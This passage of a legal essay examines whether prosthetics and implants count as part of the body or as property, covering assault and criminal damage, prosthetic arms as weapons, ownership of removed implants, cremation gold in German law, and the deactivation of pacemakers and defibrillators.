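But battery covers only intentional contact, and people often damage devices through carelessness. Motherboard's *Is Harm to a Prosthetic Limb Property Damage or Personal Injury?* describes how an airline irreparably damaged the powered mobility device of a quadriplegic veteran named Collins in October 2009. He relied on it to get about and to protect him during episodes of low blood pressure. He spent 11 months in bed waiting for a replacement and had to hire people to run his errands. The airline offered at most $1,500 and kept asking why he couldn't use a manual wheelchair. His lawyer, Linda MacDonald Glenn, argued that the device worked as his lower limbs and was an extension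 of his body. After she showed the airline a video of it in use, he eventually received $20,000. The payment suggests that the argument can persuade an opponent, but it isn't a ruling that the device was part of him.

### Assault or criminal damage?

In England, someone who deliberately damages a prosthesis could be prosecuted for either a property offence or an offence against the person. The Oxford scholars Imogen Goold, Hannah Maslen and Cressida Auckland argue that existing law can be made to work, and would base the charge largely on whether the device was attached. The charge would be theft or criminal damage for a detached arm and common assault for one in use. Even an unsuccessful attempt to damage an attached arm might qualify as assault. They favour the assault charge because treating the attack as property damage may understate the wrong and leave the victim undercompensated.

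*Get Your Paws off of My Pixels* (2010), an article about online avatars, supports the distinction with a thought experiment. One attacker misses the victim completely, and another damages only the prosthetic limbs the victim is wearing. The article predicts that most readers will think the second attack worse, although neither injures any flesh, and concludes that attaching the limbs changes their moral status. The prediction is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attachment, because the second victim also ends up with broken prostheses, which would be a serious loss even if they were only property.

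For minor attacks, the choice between assault and criminal damage may make little difference to the sentence. In the guidelines that Quigley and Ayihongbe compared, the lowest levels of common assault and criminal damage had the same maximum, a fine of 125 to 175 percent of the offender's weekly income. Sentences differed more for assault occasioning actual bodily harm, a more serious offence. Its lowest band allowed a high-level community order, compared with a medium-level order for moderate criminal damage. At the next level up, the assault could lead to about four times as long in custody as the damage.

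These figures illustrate the difference but can't be taken as current sentences, because Quigley and Ayihongbe's footnotes date the criminal damage guideline to 2008 and the assault guideline to 2011. Goold and her colleagues, as quoted by Motherboard, described a larger difference, with a maximum of three months for damaging a detached prosthetic arm worth less than £5,000 and three years for actual bodily harm to a natural arm. They said more serious injuries carried much longer terms.

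Claims for property damage and personal injury partly overlap. English courts have let the owner of a damaged car recover profits lost while it was out of use, so someone with only a property claim for a broken prosthetic arm might recover some lost income. A personal injury claim can also cover pain, lost abilities, medical expenses, special equipment and a move to suitable accommodation.

### A ponytail and a prosthetic leg

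The heavier criminal penalties therefore depend on whether breaking a prosthesis can count as actual bodily harm. English judges define this as a hurt or injury that interferes with the victim's health or comfort and is more than "merely transient and trifling". In *Locating the Body in 'Bodily Harm'* (2019), Bennett tests this definition against a case about hair.

In June 2005 a man pushed his former partner onto a bed and cut off her ponytail with kitchen scissors. He didn't cut her skin, and there was no evidence of a diagnosable psychological injury, so the trial court acquitted him. In *DPP v Smith* (2006) the High Court held that cutting hair could be actual bodily harm and sent the case back for trial. Sir Igor Judge said that even if hair above the scalp is dead tissue, it is part of the body while attached to it, and intrinsic to each individual's identity. He also said that hair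 is relevant to a person's autonomy, though his decision did not depend on this.

Much of this reasoning applies to a prosthetic leg. It is attached to its wearer, many wearers think of it as part of themselves, and it probably does more for their autonomy than a ponytail. Like the hair, it isn't living tissue. A technician can repair the leg and breaking it is painless, but bodily harm need not be permanent and can affect a numb part of the body. The prosecution would still have to show an effect on health or comfort, which should be easy if the victim can no longer walk.

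Bennett doubts that attachment, identity and autonomy are the right tests, because clothes, jewellery and tattoos could pass them too. A judge who did not want to extend "bodily harm" from hair to devices could also point out that the body grows hair. But judges have already read the phrase in ways its Victorian drafters could not have foreseen. In *R v Chan-Fook* (1994) the Court of Appeal held that the body includes the nervous system and the brain, and English courts now accept a diagnosed psychiatric condition as bodily harm.

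Bennett proposes understanding the body as the means by which a person experiences the world and participates in it. This explains why a leg matters more than an earring, but it could also cover a wheelchair, and for some people a phone, unless courts still required some form of attachment.

In a University of Oxford moot problem, an invented appeal for law students to argue, Ms Dwinn appeals two convictions, one for actual bodily harm involving another woman's prosthetic leg and one for possessing an imitation firearm. Against the firearms conviction, she argues that a prosthetic limb counts as part of the body, like the robber's fingers in *Bentham*, so it can't be an imitation firearm. Against the assault conviction, she argues the opposite, that a prosthetic leg isn't part of the body, so damaging it is only property damage.

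### Can an arm be a weapon?

Real courts have faced the firearms half of that puzzle in a different form, because many American statutes punish an assault more severely if the attacker used a weapon. In July 1993, four men in Gilroy, California, beat a rollerblader, mostly with kicks, and left him with a concussion and a broken thumb. The statute covered assault with a "deadly weapon or instrument" and, separately, assault by force likely to cause great bodily injury. The prosecutor told the jury that hands and feet could be deadly weapons.

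In *People v. Aguilar* (1997), the Supreme Court of California rejected that argument and held that a deadly weapon must be "extrinsic to the human body". The original 1872 offence mentioned only weapons, instruments and other things. Legislators added the words about force in 1874, which would have been unnecessary if fists already counted as weapons. The court accepted that steel-toed boots could be deadly weapons even though bare feet could not. The guilty verdict stood despite the prosecutor's mistake, because either part of the statute required the jury to assess the force used.

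New York's highest court reached a similar conclusion in *People v. Owusu* (1999). Maxwell Owusu had bitten a man's finger during a fight, so hard that he severed nerves. The majority held that teeth cannot be a "dangerous instrument". It reasoned that the law punishes attackers more for using a device because they have chosen to make the attack more dangerous, but Owusu's teeth were part of him. The majority also feared that, if body parts counted, a heavyweight boxer who threatened a punch could face a more serious charge than an ordinary man who beat someone to death. One dissenting judge objected that this excluded every part of a person's "natural body", however the attacker used it.

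In 2012, the New York Court of Appeals applied the rule to David Plunkett, an HIV-positive man sentenced to ten years for aggravated assault after biting a police officer. Prosecutors had named his teeth as the dangerous instrument. The court vacated that conviction. The Center for HIV Law and Policy's *People v. Plunkett* (2012) summarises the decision as excluding bodily fluids, as well as body parts, from the definition of a dangerous instrument.

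The Arizona Court of Appeals considered a case involving a prosthetic arm in *State v. Schaffer* (2002). David Schaffer had refused to move from his hospital room. During the argument that followed, he swung his prosthetic arm at a security officer and hit the officer on the head, causing an abrasion. The state's supreme court had held in *State v. Gordon* (1989) that fists are not dangerous instruments, according to LexPlug's summary of the case. Schaffer argued that his plastic and metal prosthesis was his arm because he used it as one. The trial court dismissed the charge of using a dangerous instrument.

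The appeal court reinstated it. Bennett reports that the judges refused to count a prosthesis as a body part, because it only stands in for one that is missing, and likened hitting someone with it to using a rock, a gun or a knife. California's compensation cases had treated an artificial leg like a natural one because it replaced a missing limb, whereas the Arizona judges treated it differently for the same reason. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2024) still cited *Schaffer*, alongside a ruling that a dog may be a dangerous instrument.

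Schaffer would have had a good argument under the New York majority's reasoning. His arm came with him, just as Owusu's teeth did, and he didn't pick it up to make the fight more dangerous. The best reply is that plastic and metal can do more damage than flesh. California's judges would let a jury treat steel-toed boots as weapons even if the wearer had put them on only to go to work, and a New York appeal court accepted that a cast or brace on a forearm was a dangerous instrument. The Arizona court held only that a prosthetic arm can be a dangerous instrument, and left a jury to decide whether Schaffer had used his as one. Even so, he faced a charge he would have avoided if he had thrown a similar punch with a natural fist.

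*Schaffer* doesn't imply that an attack on the same arm would be only property damage. Under the Restatement, snatching someone's cane is a battery, even though the owner could also use the cane as a weapon. A prosthesis can likewise be a weapon when its wearer swings it and part of the person when someone else attacks it. The weapon rule addresses how dangerous an attack was, while the battery rule protects the victim's dignity. But the Arizona judges stated their conclusion in general terms, so a defendant accused of smashing someone's artificial arm could quote it.

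### Attacks on the software

An attacker may be able to interfere with a device without touching it. In England, the obvious charge would be under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers unauthorised access, impairing a computer's operation, and causing or risking serious damage. The Act deliberately does not define a computer, so Quigley and Ayihongbe think it probably covers implants. But they object that its focus on computers may not account for what happens to the patient. They argue that hacking an implant is, to some extent, hacking the person, so offences such as assault, manslaughter and murder should also be available.

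Stopping a pacemaker to kill its wearer can be murder, because murder doesn't depend on the method of killing. The prosecution must prove the intent and show that the interference caused the death. Causation could be difficult to prove if the victim already had a dangerous heart condition. Manslaughter is harder to prove when the person who altered the device meant well. Quigley and Ayihongbe imagine someone who accidentally kills a patient by modifying their pacemaker to improve it. A jury would have to find that a reasonable person would have recognised the modification as dangerous, and it might not, because the technology is so unfamiliar.

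Neither homicide charge requires a court to treat the pacemaker as part of the body, because the victim's death is the required harm. Charges for some lesser injuries may not require it either. If interference with a deep brain stimulator caused a diagnosed psychiatric condition, *Chan-Fook* would support treating that condition as bodily harm, though the prosecution would still have to show that sending a signal to the device was an assault.

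The classification matters most when an attack disables a device but leaves the body unharmed. Suppose someone remotely shuts down the decoder that the man with ALS uses to speak, and he can't talk to anyone for a day. The Computer Misuse Act would cover the interference with his computers. A charge of actual bodily harm would be much more difficult, because his tissue is uninjured and a day's distress isn't a psychiatric illness. Bennett's definition of the body might cover the decoder, since the man takes part in the world through it, but a judge following *Smith* would first ask whether software on a cart is attached to him the way hair is.

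## Who owns an implant?

A court can convict someone of using a pacemaker to commit murder without deciding who owned it, but a hospital that removes an implant has to decide whether to give it to the patient, send it to the manufacturer or throw it away. In *Ownership of removed orthopaedic implants*, Johnson, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) asked 37 staff in a British orthopaedic department who owns a removed implant. Sixty percent said the health organisation, 38 percent said the patient, and the rest thought it depended on who had paid. More than half thought patients should not be allowed to keep their old implants, although official British guidance had said for 40 years that they should.

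The legal owner of an artificial hip may change when a supplier sells it to a hospital, when a surgeon implants it in a patient, and when it is removed in another operation or recovered after cremation. Ownership of an implant covers only the physical object. The manufacturer typically licenses any software, and separate rules govern any recorded data.

### Before and during surgery

Ownership is simplest before surgery. Quigley and Ayihongbe describe a new device as ordinary personal property, which people can buy and sell. The patient is rarely the buyer. In Germany a distributor or the hospital buys the device, so the patient usually has no contract with the manufacturer, according to Zipfel's Heidelberg doctoral thesis on liability for implants, *Arzt- und Krankenhausträgerhaftung bei der Implantation von Medizinprodukten*.

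Zipfel argues that a hospital typically owes an inpatient a competent operation, a device free of defects, and ownership of that device. Hospitals and patients seldom agree to this explicitly, so Zipfel derives the duty from what a patient can reasonably expect and from how completely the patient depends on the hospital. On this view, the contract is partly a treatment contract and partly a sales contract.

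Under the prevailing German doctrine, nobody can own an implant once it is in place. A hospital selling an implant to a patient would therefore have to transfer ownership before the surgeon finishes implanting it, when the patient may be unconscious.

### Inside the body

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2015), stated the doctrine in a case about gold from dead people's teeth. An artificial part belongs to the body if it has become involved in the wearer's bodily functions and nobody can remove it without injuring the body. It then stops being a thing in the legal sense, so nobody owns an implanted hip, including the patient. The wearer's right of personality, which protects people's bodies and their control over them, covers the artificial part as it covers a natural one.

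Austrian scholars reason similarly. Section 285 of Austria's civil code defines a thing as whatever is distinct from a person and serves human use. *Grundlagen des Sachenrechts*, a property law textbook published by Verlag Österreich, traces this division between persons and things to the Roman jurist Gaius. Mayer (2010), in *Der Umgang mit der Leiche*, a Vienna thesis on the treatment of corpses, applies it to devices by treating an artificial part as belonging to the body if only a medical procedure can remove it. Gold teeth, fixed dental bridges and pacemakers therefore count as parts of the body, but artificial arms and legs and removable toupees do not.

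This is more precise than the English phrase "separate and distinct" in *Bentham*. It would settle the status of an artificial hand, which is a thing if the wearer can unstrap it and part of the wearer if a surgeon has anchored it in the bone. But it gives great weight to how a device is attached and hardly any to how much the wearer depends on it. The dentures that Pennsylvania's judges considered as much a part of the body as natural teeth would be things in Austria. The man with ALS needs both his four electrode grids and a cart of computers to speak, but only the grids would be part of him.

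German doctors receive different advice. Markewitz, Aschendorff and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations of the Association of the Scientific Medical Societies in Germany's (AWMF)*, write that an implant becomes the patient's property on insertion and remains so after removal. They cite section 90 of the German Civil Code, which defines things as physical objects, and section 947(2), under which the owner of the main thing also owns whatever is joined to it. The owner of a car, for example, also owns the new paint on it.

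The second provision applies only if the patient's body is the main thing and the patient owns it, but the prevailing doctrine rejects both ideas. Markewitz and colleagues don't explain why the provision would still apply, and they warn that their recommendations are no substitute for legal advice. Their conclusion is still popular. The German health insurer TK offers patients a form letter, *Herausgabe des Explantats*, that cites the same provisions to demand a removed device from the hospital. In Austria, Springer Medizin (2017) told its medical readers that implants belong to the patient once they are in the body.

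While the device stays in place, the two views usually lead to the same result, because under both the hospital no longer owns it. They differ on what the patient may do with it. An owner can sell a thing or pledge it as security for a loan. If a woman owned her pacemaker in the ordinary sense, she could sell it while it was still in her chest, and a stranger would then own a device that helps regulate her heartbeat. *The ethics of explantation* avoids this by comparing the patient's right to the right to vote, which a person holds but can't sell. The German doctrine achieves something similar by taking the device out of property law.

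### The British notice

Under guidance that Britain's Department of Health and Social Security issued in a 1983 notice, an implant "becomes the property of the person in whom it has been implanted". It remains the patient's property after removal, and it becomes part of the patient's estate at death unless there is a specific provision to the contrary. Britain's medicines and devices regulator told Johnson and colleagues that nobody had updated the guidance since. They list it among the relevant law and conclude that the patient owns the implant.

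Quigley and Ayihongbe doubt the notice's legal basis and say it almost certainly contradicts established law on people, living or dead, and on medical devices. When they wrote, the courts had not yet tested whether an implanted device remains property, stops being property or acquires some mixed status. The notice's position does not become law because the regulator and several medical negligence firms have repeated it.

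The notice may be open to a more favourable reading. A health authority that has bought an artificial hip can give it away, and a government instruction to treat implants as the patient's property looks much like a decision to do so. That would explain how an NHS patient could come to own the hip, but not how a patient in a private hospital could. *Bentham* doesn't completely rule out this reading, because it concerned possession, and people can own things they don't possess, such as a book they have lent out. The remaining difficulty is the older principle that nobody owns their own limbs. A judge who considered a working hip to be a limb would have to reject the notice, at least until the hip was removed.

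The department seems to have had practical aims. The notice also covered the removal of pacemakers after death. In the House of Lords in March 1984, Baroness Masham complained that family doctors hadn't received the guidance and were spending a great deal of time ringing hospitals to ask whether anyone wanted a dead patient's pacemaker (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 March 1984 vol 449 cc6-7*). The minister called this a peripheral matter for family doctors. About 20,000 pacemakers were in place in the United Kingdom in 1982. When another peer asked whether there was a ready market in used ones, the minister said no.

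### After removal

Once a surgeon removes an artificial hip, it is a thing again on every view, and someone can own it. German and Austrian law treat natural body parts the same way. Mayer reports that a part removed from a living person becomes a thing belonging to that person. The article *Wem gehört das Zahngold Verstorbener* (2014) applies the idea to a gold-filled tooth. When a dentist pulls the tooth, the gold becomes a thing again and probably belongs to the patient.

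A patient probably owns dental gold once it is removed, but if the patient did not own it while it was in place, the later ownership needs an explanation. One explanation is that the patient's earlier ownership revives, but this works only if the dentist or hospital had transferred ownership before fitting the device. Another is that whatever leaves a person's body belongs to that person, which is the rule for a removed appendix. The second explanation seems better for implants because it doesn't depend on paperwork from an operation that may have taken place 20 years earlier.

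In practice, the patient's ownership consists mainly of a choice on a consent form. Under the German recommendations, patients can take the device home, have the hospital discard it, or transfer ownership to the hospital, for instance for teaching. The hospital needs the patient's documented consent to give the device to anyone else, including the federal authority that investigates faulty devices.

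A patient who owns a removed implant can't always decide what happens to it. German law forbids anyone to discard a device suspected of involvement in a serious incident until the authority has completed its risk assessment. Markewitz and colleagues also say that patients can't have small screws and wires back after a microbiological examination. The laboratory uses reagents of animal origin, and nobody can guarantee that the parts are free of prions, the proteins that cause certain fatal brain diseases.

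British practice is less formal. An 85-year-old woman asked before her operation to keep the pieces of her broken hip implant, and Johnson and colleagues report that staff washed them and gave them to her in a clear sample bag. The 1983 notice anticipated that a health authority might want to keep an implant for examination, and the regulator supplies a consent form for such cases. Many hospitals collect old implants for incineration, as they do used needles. If the notice is correct, those hospitals may be destroying their patients' property.

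Local policy matters a great deal in the United States too. Infection Control Today, a trade magazine, told a reader that patients in many states have a legal right to their removed implants because they paid for them. This reason is weak, since an insurer often pays most of the bill and hardly anyone thinks the insurer owns the implant. Under the breast implant policy at SUNY Downstate, a New York hospital, staff discard removed implants unless the patient asks for them back. Patients learn this during the consent process before surgery, and those who want their implants must sign a release form. If someone has notified the hospital of a coming lawsuit, it stores the implants indefinitely.

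This policy can work without anyone deciding who owns the implants. If the patient owns them, the hospital may throw them away if she says nothing. If the hospital owns them, it has still promised to return them on request. Ownership would matter if the hospital ignored the form and sold them, because only an owner could demand their value.

*The ethics of explantation* argues that the patient's strong right to an implant depends on what it does in the body, so the right ends when the implant comes out. On this view, a hospital could then own the device, examine it or offer it to another patient without wronging anybody. In the 1990s, when hospitals in rich countries still reused pacemakers, Sweden gave ownership to the centre that had implanted the device, while Canada and the Netherlands gave it to the patient and then to the heirs. Sweden's rule makes reuse easier, but the patient may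 need the device as evidence against the hospital that implanted it, which is a good reason not to let that hospital decide what happens to it.

### Gold in the ashes

If the device is still in place when the patient dies, it can't be returned to the patient. German judges have faced this problem mostly because dental gold survives cremation and is valuable enough to steal.

After each cremation at a crematorium in Hamburg, workers raked through the remains. They removed artificial joints and other large metal parts, which would have damaged the mill that grinds the bones, and the crematorium sold these. The workers were instructed to put dental gold and scraps of jewellery in a separate container. Hamburg's cemetery operator planned to sell this metal and give the money to a children's cancer charity, but several workers kept gold for themselves. The regional court calculated that one of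 them had gained more than €178,000. Another worker's wife sold refineries the gold he had kept.

Under German law, theft requires a thing that belongs to someone else, so taking gold from cremated remains isn't theft if nobody owns the gold. Aeternitas' *Die rechtliche Beurteilung von Implantaten in der Totenasche*, a legal opinion from a German consumer group for burial matters, explains why nobody does. The patient didn't own the gold during life because it was part of the body. Heirs inherit only what the dead person owned, so they didn't acquire it either. A corpse has no owner. Once the fire separates the gold from the remains, someone could own it, but nobody does yet.

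The regional court instead convicted the workers of disturbing the peace of the dead, which includes taking a dead person's ashes without authority, and of aiding a breach of official custody. It gave them all suspended sentences. On appeal, they could argue that gold does not count as ashes.

Germany's regional appeal courts had disagreed about what counts as ash. The court in Bamberg included everything left of burnt material, and the Hamburg court also included gold. The court in Nuremberg limited the word to powdery residue, which excludes anything the fire leaves whole. In a note on the case, *Störung der Totenruhe „Asche“ i.S.d. § 168 Abs.1 StGB*, Safferling suspects that prosecutors chose to start in the regional court so that an appeal would go to the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), which had never ruled on dental gold.

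The BGH sided with Bamberg and Hamburg. It found that ordinary usage was not uniform, and quoted encyclopaedias from 1882 and 1929 that defined ash as the incombustible matter left after burning. The criminal code of 1871 protected only corpses and their parts. When legislators added ashes in 1953, they relied on drafts going back to 1909, which were meant to give cremated remains the same protection as buried ones. The court also considered the purpose of the offence, which is to protect the public's sense of reverence and the dead person's dignity. Mourners regard a gold tooth as part of the body, so their reverence extends to it.

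The judges accepted that the gold had become a thing again when the fire separated it from the body. They said this made no difference, because the protection of the dead doesn't depend on whether a particular part is a thing.

The Nuremberg reading is arguably closer to what most people mean by ash, and Aeternitas thinks it has the better arguments. But under that reading, a worker at a private crematorium who pocketed the gold might have committed none of these offences. Nobody can steal gold that has no owner, and breach of official custody applies only where a public body is looking after the remains. The judges didn't give this as a reason, but it is an unwelcome result of treating implants as part of the person. The doctrine protects patients from other people's property claims, but it leaves valuable metal without an owner once they have died and can't object.

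### Heirs or next of kin?

German law allows a person to become the owner of an ownerless thing by taking it, unless somebody else has a prior right to take it. Aeternitas reports that scholars disagree about who has that right. Some say the heirs do, because gold is an asset and heirs receive the dead person's assets. Others say the next of kin who arrange the funeral do, because even valuable parts of a body should be treated with reverence. The heirs and next of kin are often the same people. When they differ, for instance because a man left everything to a charity, most scholars who favour the heirs still require the family's approval.

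A minority view would avoid the problem by holding that an implant stops being part of the body at death, so whatever ownership existed before the operation revives and passes to the heirs. Aeternitas objects that the body only becomes a thing at death, so there was no ownership during life for anyone to inherit. Another difficulty is that a hospital that had never transferred ownership of an artificial hip to the patient could apparently claim it back after the patient's death.

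The crematorium has no right to the metal. If it keeps an implant without permission, Aeternitas says, the implant remains ownerless. A family that asks only for a cremation hasn't given that permission. The employer can still have a claim against a dishonest worker. Safferling notes that Germany's Federal Labour Court considered in 2014 whether one of the Hamburg defendants owed damages under a rule that makes people hand over what they obtain while acting for someone else. Such a claim doesn't require the employer to own the gold.

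According to Aeternitas, the BGH's ruling does not prevent crematoria from removing artificial hips or gold if the person entitled to the remains agrees, although some writers in the funeral trade concluded that these had to be buried with the ashes whatever the family wanted. The judges interpreted one criminal offence, which is committed only if someone takes remains without that person's agreement. The burial laws of the individual German states determine what must go into an urn. In October 2020, only Hamburg required the burial of implants. Brandenburg and Lower Saxony had expressly exempted them, and Saxony required the removal of some implants before cremation for environmental and safety reasons.

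Aeternitas also points out that if burial law counted all residue as ash, families would have to bury the dust from the crematorium's exhaust filters, which is sometimes highly toxic. This is a good argument against copying the criminal definition into burial law. The courts haven't finally settled who may claim the metal, so the group advises crematoria to get consent from both the heirs and the next of kin.

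Austria has a similar doctrine. Mayer reports that most Austrian scholars regard a corpse as a thing, but an Austrian court decision published by Jusline describes the opposite view as prevailing. Under either view, heirs don't inherit the body. Mayer goes further than many colleagues and argues that nobody can acquire ownership of a corpse, not even a museum or an anatomy institute. A pacemaker or gold tooth shares the corpse's status until someone removes it from the body. An artificial leg was never part of the body, so it should pass to the heirs.

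Under the British notice, the heirs would own everything, including the pacemaker. This rule is much simpler, and if it also covered dental work, a crematorium worker who took a gold tooth would be committing theft. An English court might not accept it, because English law has traditionally recognised no property in a corpse.

### Parts that are meant to go back

Under German doctrine, a removed body part becomes a thing, but the BGH (1993) made an exception in a case about stored sperm. A man had sperm frozen before an operation that would leave him sterile, and a university clinic lost it through its own fault. The lower courts treated the sperm as a thing and therefore rejected his claim for pain and suffering.

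The BGH called this too narrow. It held that the law protects the body as the basis of a person's existence and self-determination, not simply as physical matter. When surgeons remove skin or bone to put back into the same patient later, the tissue still forms a "functional unity" with the body while it is outside, and destroying it injures the patient. If the patient doesn't intend it to return, as with a donated kidney, the tissue becomes a thing once it is separated. Even then, a donor may be able to claim damages from someone who uses it against the donor's wishes.

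Sperm fitted neither description, since it had left the man's body for good but was still meant to perform one of the body's functions. The judges compared it with a woman's egg cells, which doctors remove, fertilise and return to her. The sperm was the man's only chance of having genetic children. The judges saw no reason to protect him less than the woman, so they applied the rules on bodily injury by analogy.

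The English judges in *Yearworth* relied on ownership instead, and their approach is easier to apply to devices. If a person can own stored sperm, a person can also own a steel hip after its removal, and the only dispute is who owns it. The German approach may give the patient more protection. Suppose surgeons remove a nerve stimulator to treat an infection, planning to put it back a week later, and a technician destroys it. The BGH's 2015 statement treats an implanted device as part of the body, and its 1993 reasoning protects parts that are due to return. Together they suggest that the technician has injured the patient, even though the device was outside the body at the time. An English patient would more naturally claim for damaged property, assuming that the stimulator belonged to the patient and not to the hospital.

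The two German rulings also use different tests, firm attachment in 2015 and purpose in 1993. An artificial leg that its owner takes off every night is a thing under the attachment test, but the 1993 reasoning seems to favour counting it as part of the person, because it always returns to the same bodily function. The 2015 ruling cites the earlier case only for the general rule that separated parts become things, and doesn't discuss the exception. A lawyer for someone with a brain-computer interface would want to quote the 1993 judgment, because the external computers exist only to perform a function that the body has lost.

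### Can a creditor take a prosthesis?

One disadvantage of ownership is that creditors can usually seize what a debtor owns. A strap-on artificial leg is ordinary property, and expensive, so its wearer needs a specific exemption. Section 811 of the German Code of Civil Procedure bars the seizure of things that a debtor needs for health reasons. The federal exemptions in US bankruptcy law cover "professionally prescribed health aids" for the debtor or a dependant, though many states require debtors to use the state's own list instead.

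These rules protect the leg because the debtor needs it, so the debtor doesn't have to argue that it is part of their body. The American exemption is weaker against a lender who financed the purchase and took the leg as security. Bankruptcy law lets debtors cancel some security interests in health aids, but not one that secures the purchase price, so someone who stops paying for a financed leg could still face repossession.

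An implant is safer from seizure because a bailiff can't order an operation and, under the prevailing German doctrine, an implant in the body is not legally a thing that can be seized. The same doctrine should stop a supplier from reclaiming an artificial hip once a surgeon has fitted it, even if the contract said the supplier would own it until the hospital paid. The supplier can still sue the hospital for the price.

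## Who may switch off, remove or alter an implant?

A patient who owns her pacemaker still can't switch it off herself, because this takes special programming equipment, and each manufacturer has its own (Portig, Hofacker and colleagues, 2024, *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*). Someone on a hospital ventilator can have it turned off without owning any part of it. Control over a working implant therefore depends little on who owns the hardware and much more on medical law, money for maintenance and rights in the software.

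### Turning off a heart device

A defibrillator can make dying much worse. A fifth of defibrillator patients receive painful shocks in the last weeks of life, according to *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, which Lampert, Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2010 for the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body. They quote an account of a man whose device fired 12 times in one night. Staff adjusted it and sent him home, but it started firing again the next day. A doctor can stop the shocks without surgery by reprogramming the device, and can leave its other functions running.

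Few doctors object to turning off a defibrillator's shocks, but many do it late. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* examines the records of 1,606 defibrillator patients who died between 2006 and 2022. Doctors had turned off the shocks before death for 42 percent of them, and in a third of those cases did so on the patient's last day.

Pacemakers cause more disagreement. Many patients have one because their heart sometimes beats too slowly, and without it they would feel faint or tired but would probably live. Others depend on it. By one definition, a patient is dependent if the heart does not beat at least 30 times a minute on its own when a doctor turns the pacing down for ten seconds. Portig and colleagues cite a study in which 131 of 802 patients met this definition. If a doctor switches off such a patient's pacemaker, a slow backup rhythm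 normally takes over, but the patient may lose consciousness, develop heart failure or die.

Lampert and colleagues concluded that any patient capable of making the decision may have either device turned off, even if they are not terminally ill. They said this is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia, because the doctor intends to end a treatment the patient finds burdensome, not to end the patient's life, and the patient then dies of the underlying heart disease. A doctor who continues a treatment after the patient has refused it commits battery, even if the doctor means well.

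Lampert and colleagues based their legal argument on American cases about other devices. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that Karen Quinlan had a right to refuse a ventilator, although her doctors believed she would die without it. In *Cruzan* (1990) the US Supreme Court treated a feeding tube as medical treatment like any other. The court later distinguished refusing treatment from assisted suicide in *Vacco*, where Chief Justice Rehnquist traced the right to refuse treatment to bodily integrity and "freedom from unwanted touching". Lampert and colleagues acknowledged that the US Supreme Court had never addressed pacemakers or defibrillators, but thought these precedents clearly covered them.

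An opponent could attack the phrase about touching. A ventilator tube touches the patient, who can ask a doctor to remove it. But if a pacemaker has become part of the patient, leaving it running touches nobody, and switching it off looks like interference with her body. Lampert and colleagues reply that the law does not distinguish between treatments inside and outside the body, and that the right belongs to the patient whatever the treatment. An American court would probably agree. But their reply assumes that a pacemaker is still a treatment years after it was implanted, which the opponent denies.

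### Biofixtures

In *Deactivating the Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, Paola and Walker called a device that has become part of a person a "biofixture". The term is based on fixtures in property law, which are things attached firmly enough to land or a building to become part of it. Someone who buys a house normally gets the boiler, for example, but not the seller's armchairs.

If a dying patient's family agrees that nobody should attempt resuscitation, may doctors infer that they should also turn off the patient's implanted defibrillator? Paola and Walker thought the answer depended partly on what kind of thing the defibrillator is. According to Sulmasy's *Within You / Without You* (2007), they considered it only partly a biofixture, so doctors could permissibly turn it off. A transplanted heart would be a complete biofixture, and nobody who opposes euthanasia would let a doctor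 deactivate it.

In *Heartbeats, Burdens, and Biofixtures* (2021), the clinical ethicist Kelsey Gipe explores whether pacemakers become part of the patient in a way that some other life-sustaining treatments do not. Gipe's *The Moral Significance of Biofixtures* (2025) discusses a woman who was not about to die but wanted her pacemaker switched off. One hospital's ethics committee and staff refused, but a team elsewhere agreed. Gipe supports the second team, but argues that switching off the pacemaker may resemble medical aid in dying more than the ordinary withdrawal of life support.

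The analogy with property law gives little support to the claim that switching off a pacemaker is killing. The rule on fixtures determines who gets the boiler when a house changes hands, but it doesn't stop the owner of the house from removing the boiler. Applied to a pacemaker, the rule would make the patient its owner and let her decide what to do with it. The claim that switching it off is killing depends mainly on a further premise, that a doctor may never stop a working part of a living person, and the law of fixtures doesn't support that premise.

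"Partly a biofixture" is also hard to apply, since a doctor can't partly turn off a pacemaker that the patient needs to stay alive. The original question about resuscitation can be answered without deciding whether the device is a biofixture. Lampert and colleagues point out that a patient may refuse chest compressions and still want the defibrillator left on, because each has its own benefits and burdens. Doctors should therefore ask about the device separately.

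### Replacement or substitute?

Sulmasy, a physician and Franciscan friar, agrees that some medical interventions become part of the patient, but denies that being inside the body is what makes them so. A hormone implant for prostate cancer is under the skin, but a doctor should remove it if the patient finds the side effects intolerable. A skin graft for a severe burn is on the surface, but removing it would cause a fatal infection, and most surgeons would refuse to do so if the patient asked because she was tired of her anti-rejection drugs.

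He also argues that how long a person has used a device should not decide whether it may be switched off. A man who has used a ventilator for 30 years after polio and decides he has had enough may have a stronger case for stopping than someone who has used one for a week.

In place of these tests Sulmasy makes two distinctions. Some treatments only push the body back towards its normal state, as a defibrillator does when it shocks a disordered heart. These are never part of the patient. Others perform a function that the body can no longer perform, and Sulmasy divides these into substitutes and replacements. A replacement restores the lost function in more or less the way the healthy body provided it. Dialysis is a substitute for a kidney, while a transplanted kidney is a replacement. Other signs of a replacement are that it

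- responds to changes in the body or its surroundings
- grows and repairs itself
- needs no outside energy or expert control
- is compatible with the immune system
- is physically integrated into the body.

Sulmasy argues that a doctor may withdraw a substitute when its burdens outweigh its benefits, but that stopping a replacement is killing. For a diabetic who is dying of cancer, insulin injections are a substitute, and her doctor may stop them. Transplanted insulin-producing cells would be a replacement, and injecting a drug to destroy them would be no different from destroying a healthy person's natural cells.

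The difficulty is that in both versions she dies of the diabetes she already had. Sulmasy defines killing as creating a new lethal condition, and allowing to die as removing a treatment for an existing one. Destroying the transplanted cells counts as creating a new condition only if they have already stopped being a treatment and become part of her. The list of signs is therefore needed to determine when that happens, because the definition can't be used to do so.

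Sulmasy's list works well for transplants but badly for machines, because several of its signs amount to being alive. A machine could take over an organ's work completely and still not count as a replacement. A pacemaker sits inside the body, responds to the heartbeat and runs for years without anyone's help, but it can't grow or heal. Lampert and colleagues class it as a substitute, though they acknowledge that others have questioned the distinction between substitutes and replacements. They consider a pig's heart valve a replacement even though it neither grows nor repairs itself, since their own list of features leaves out both abilities.

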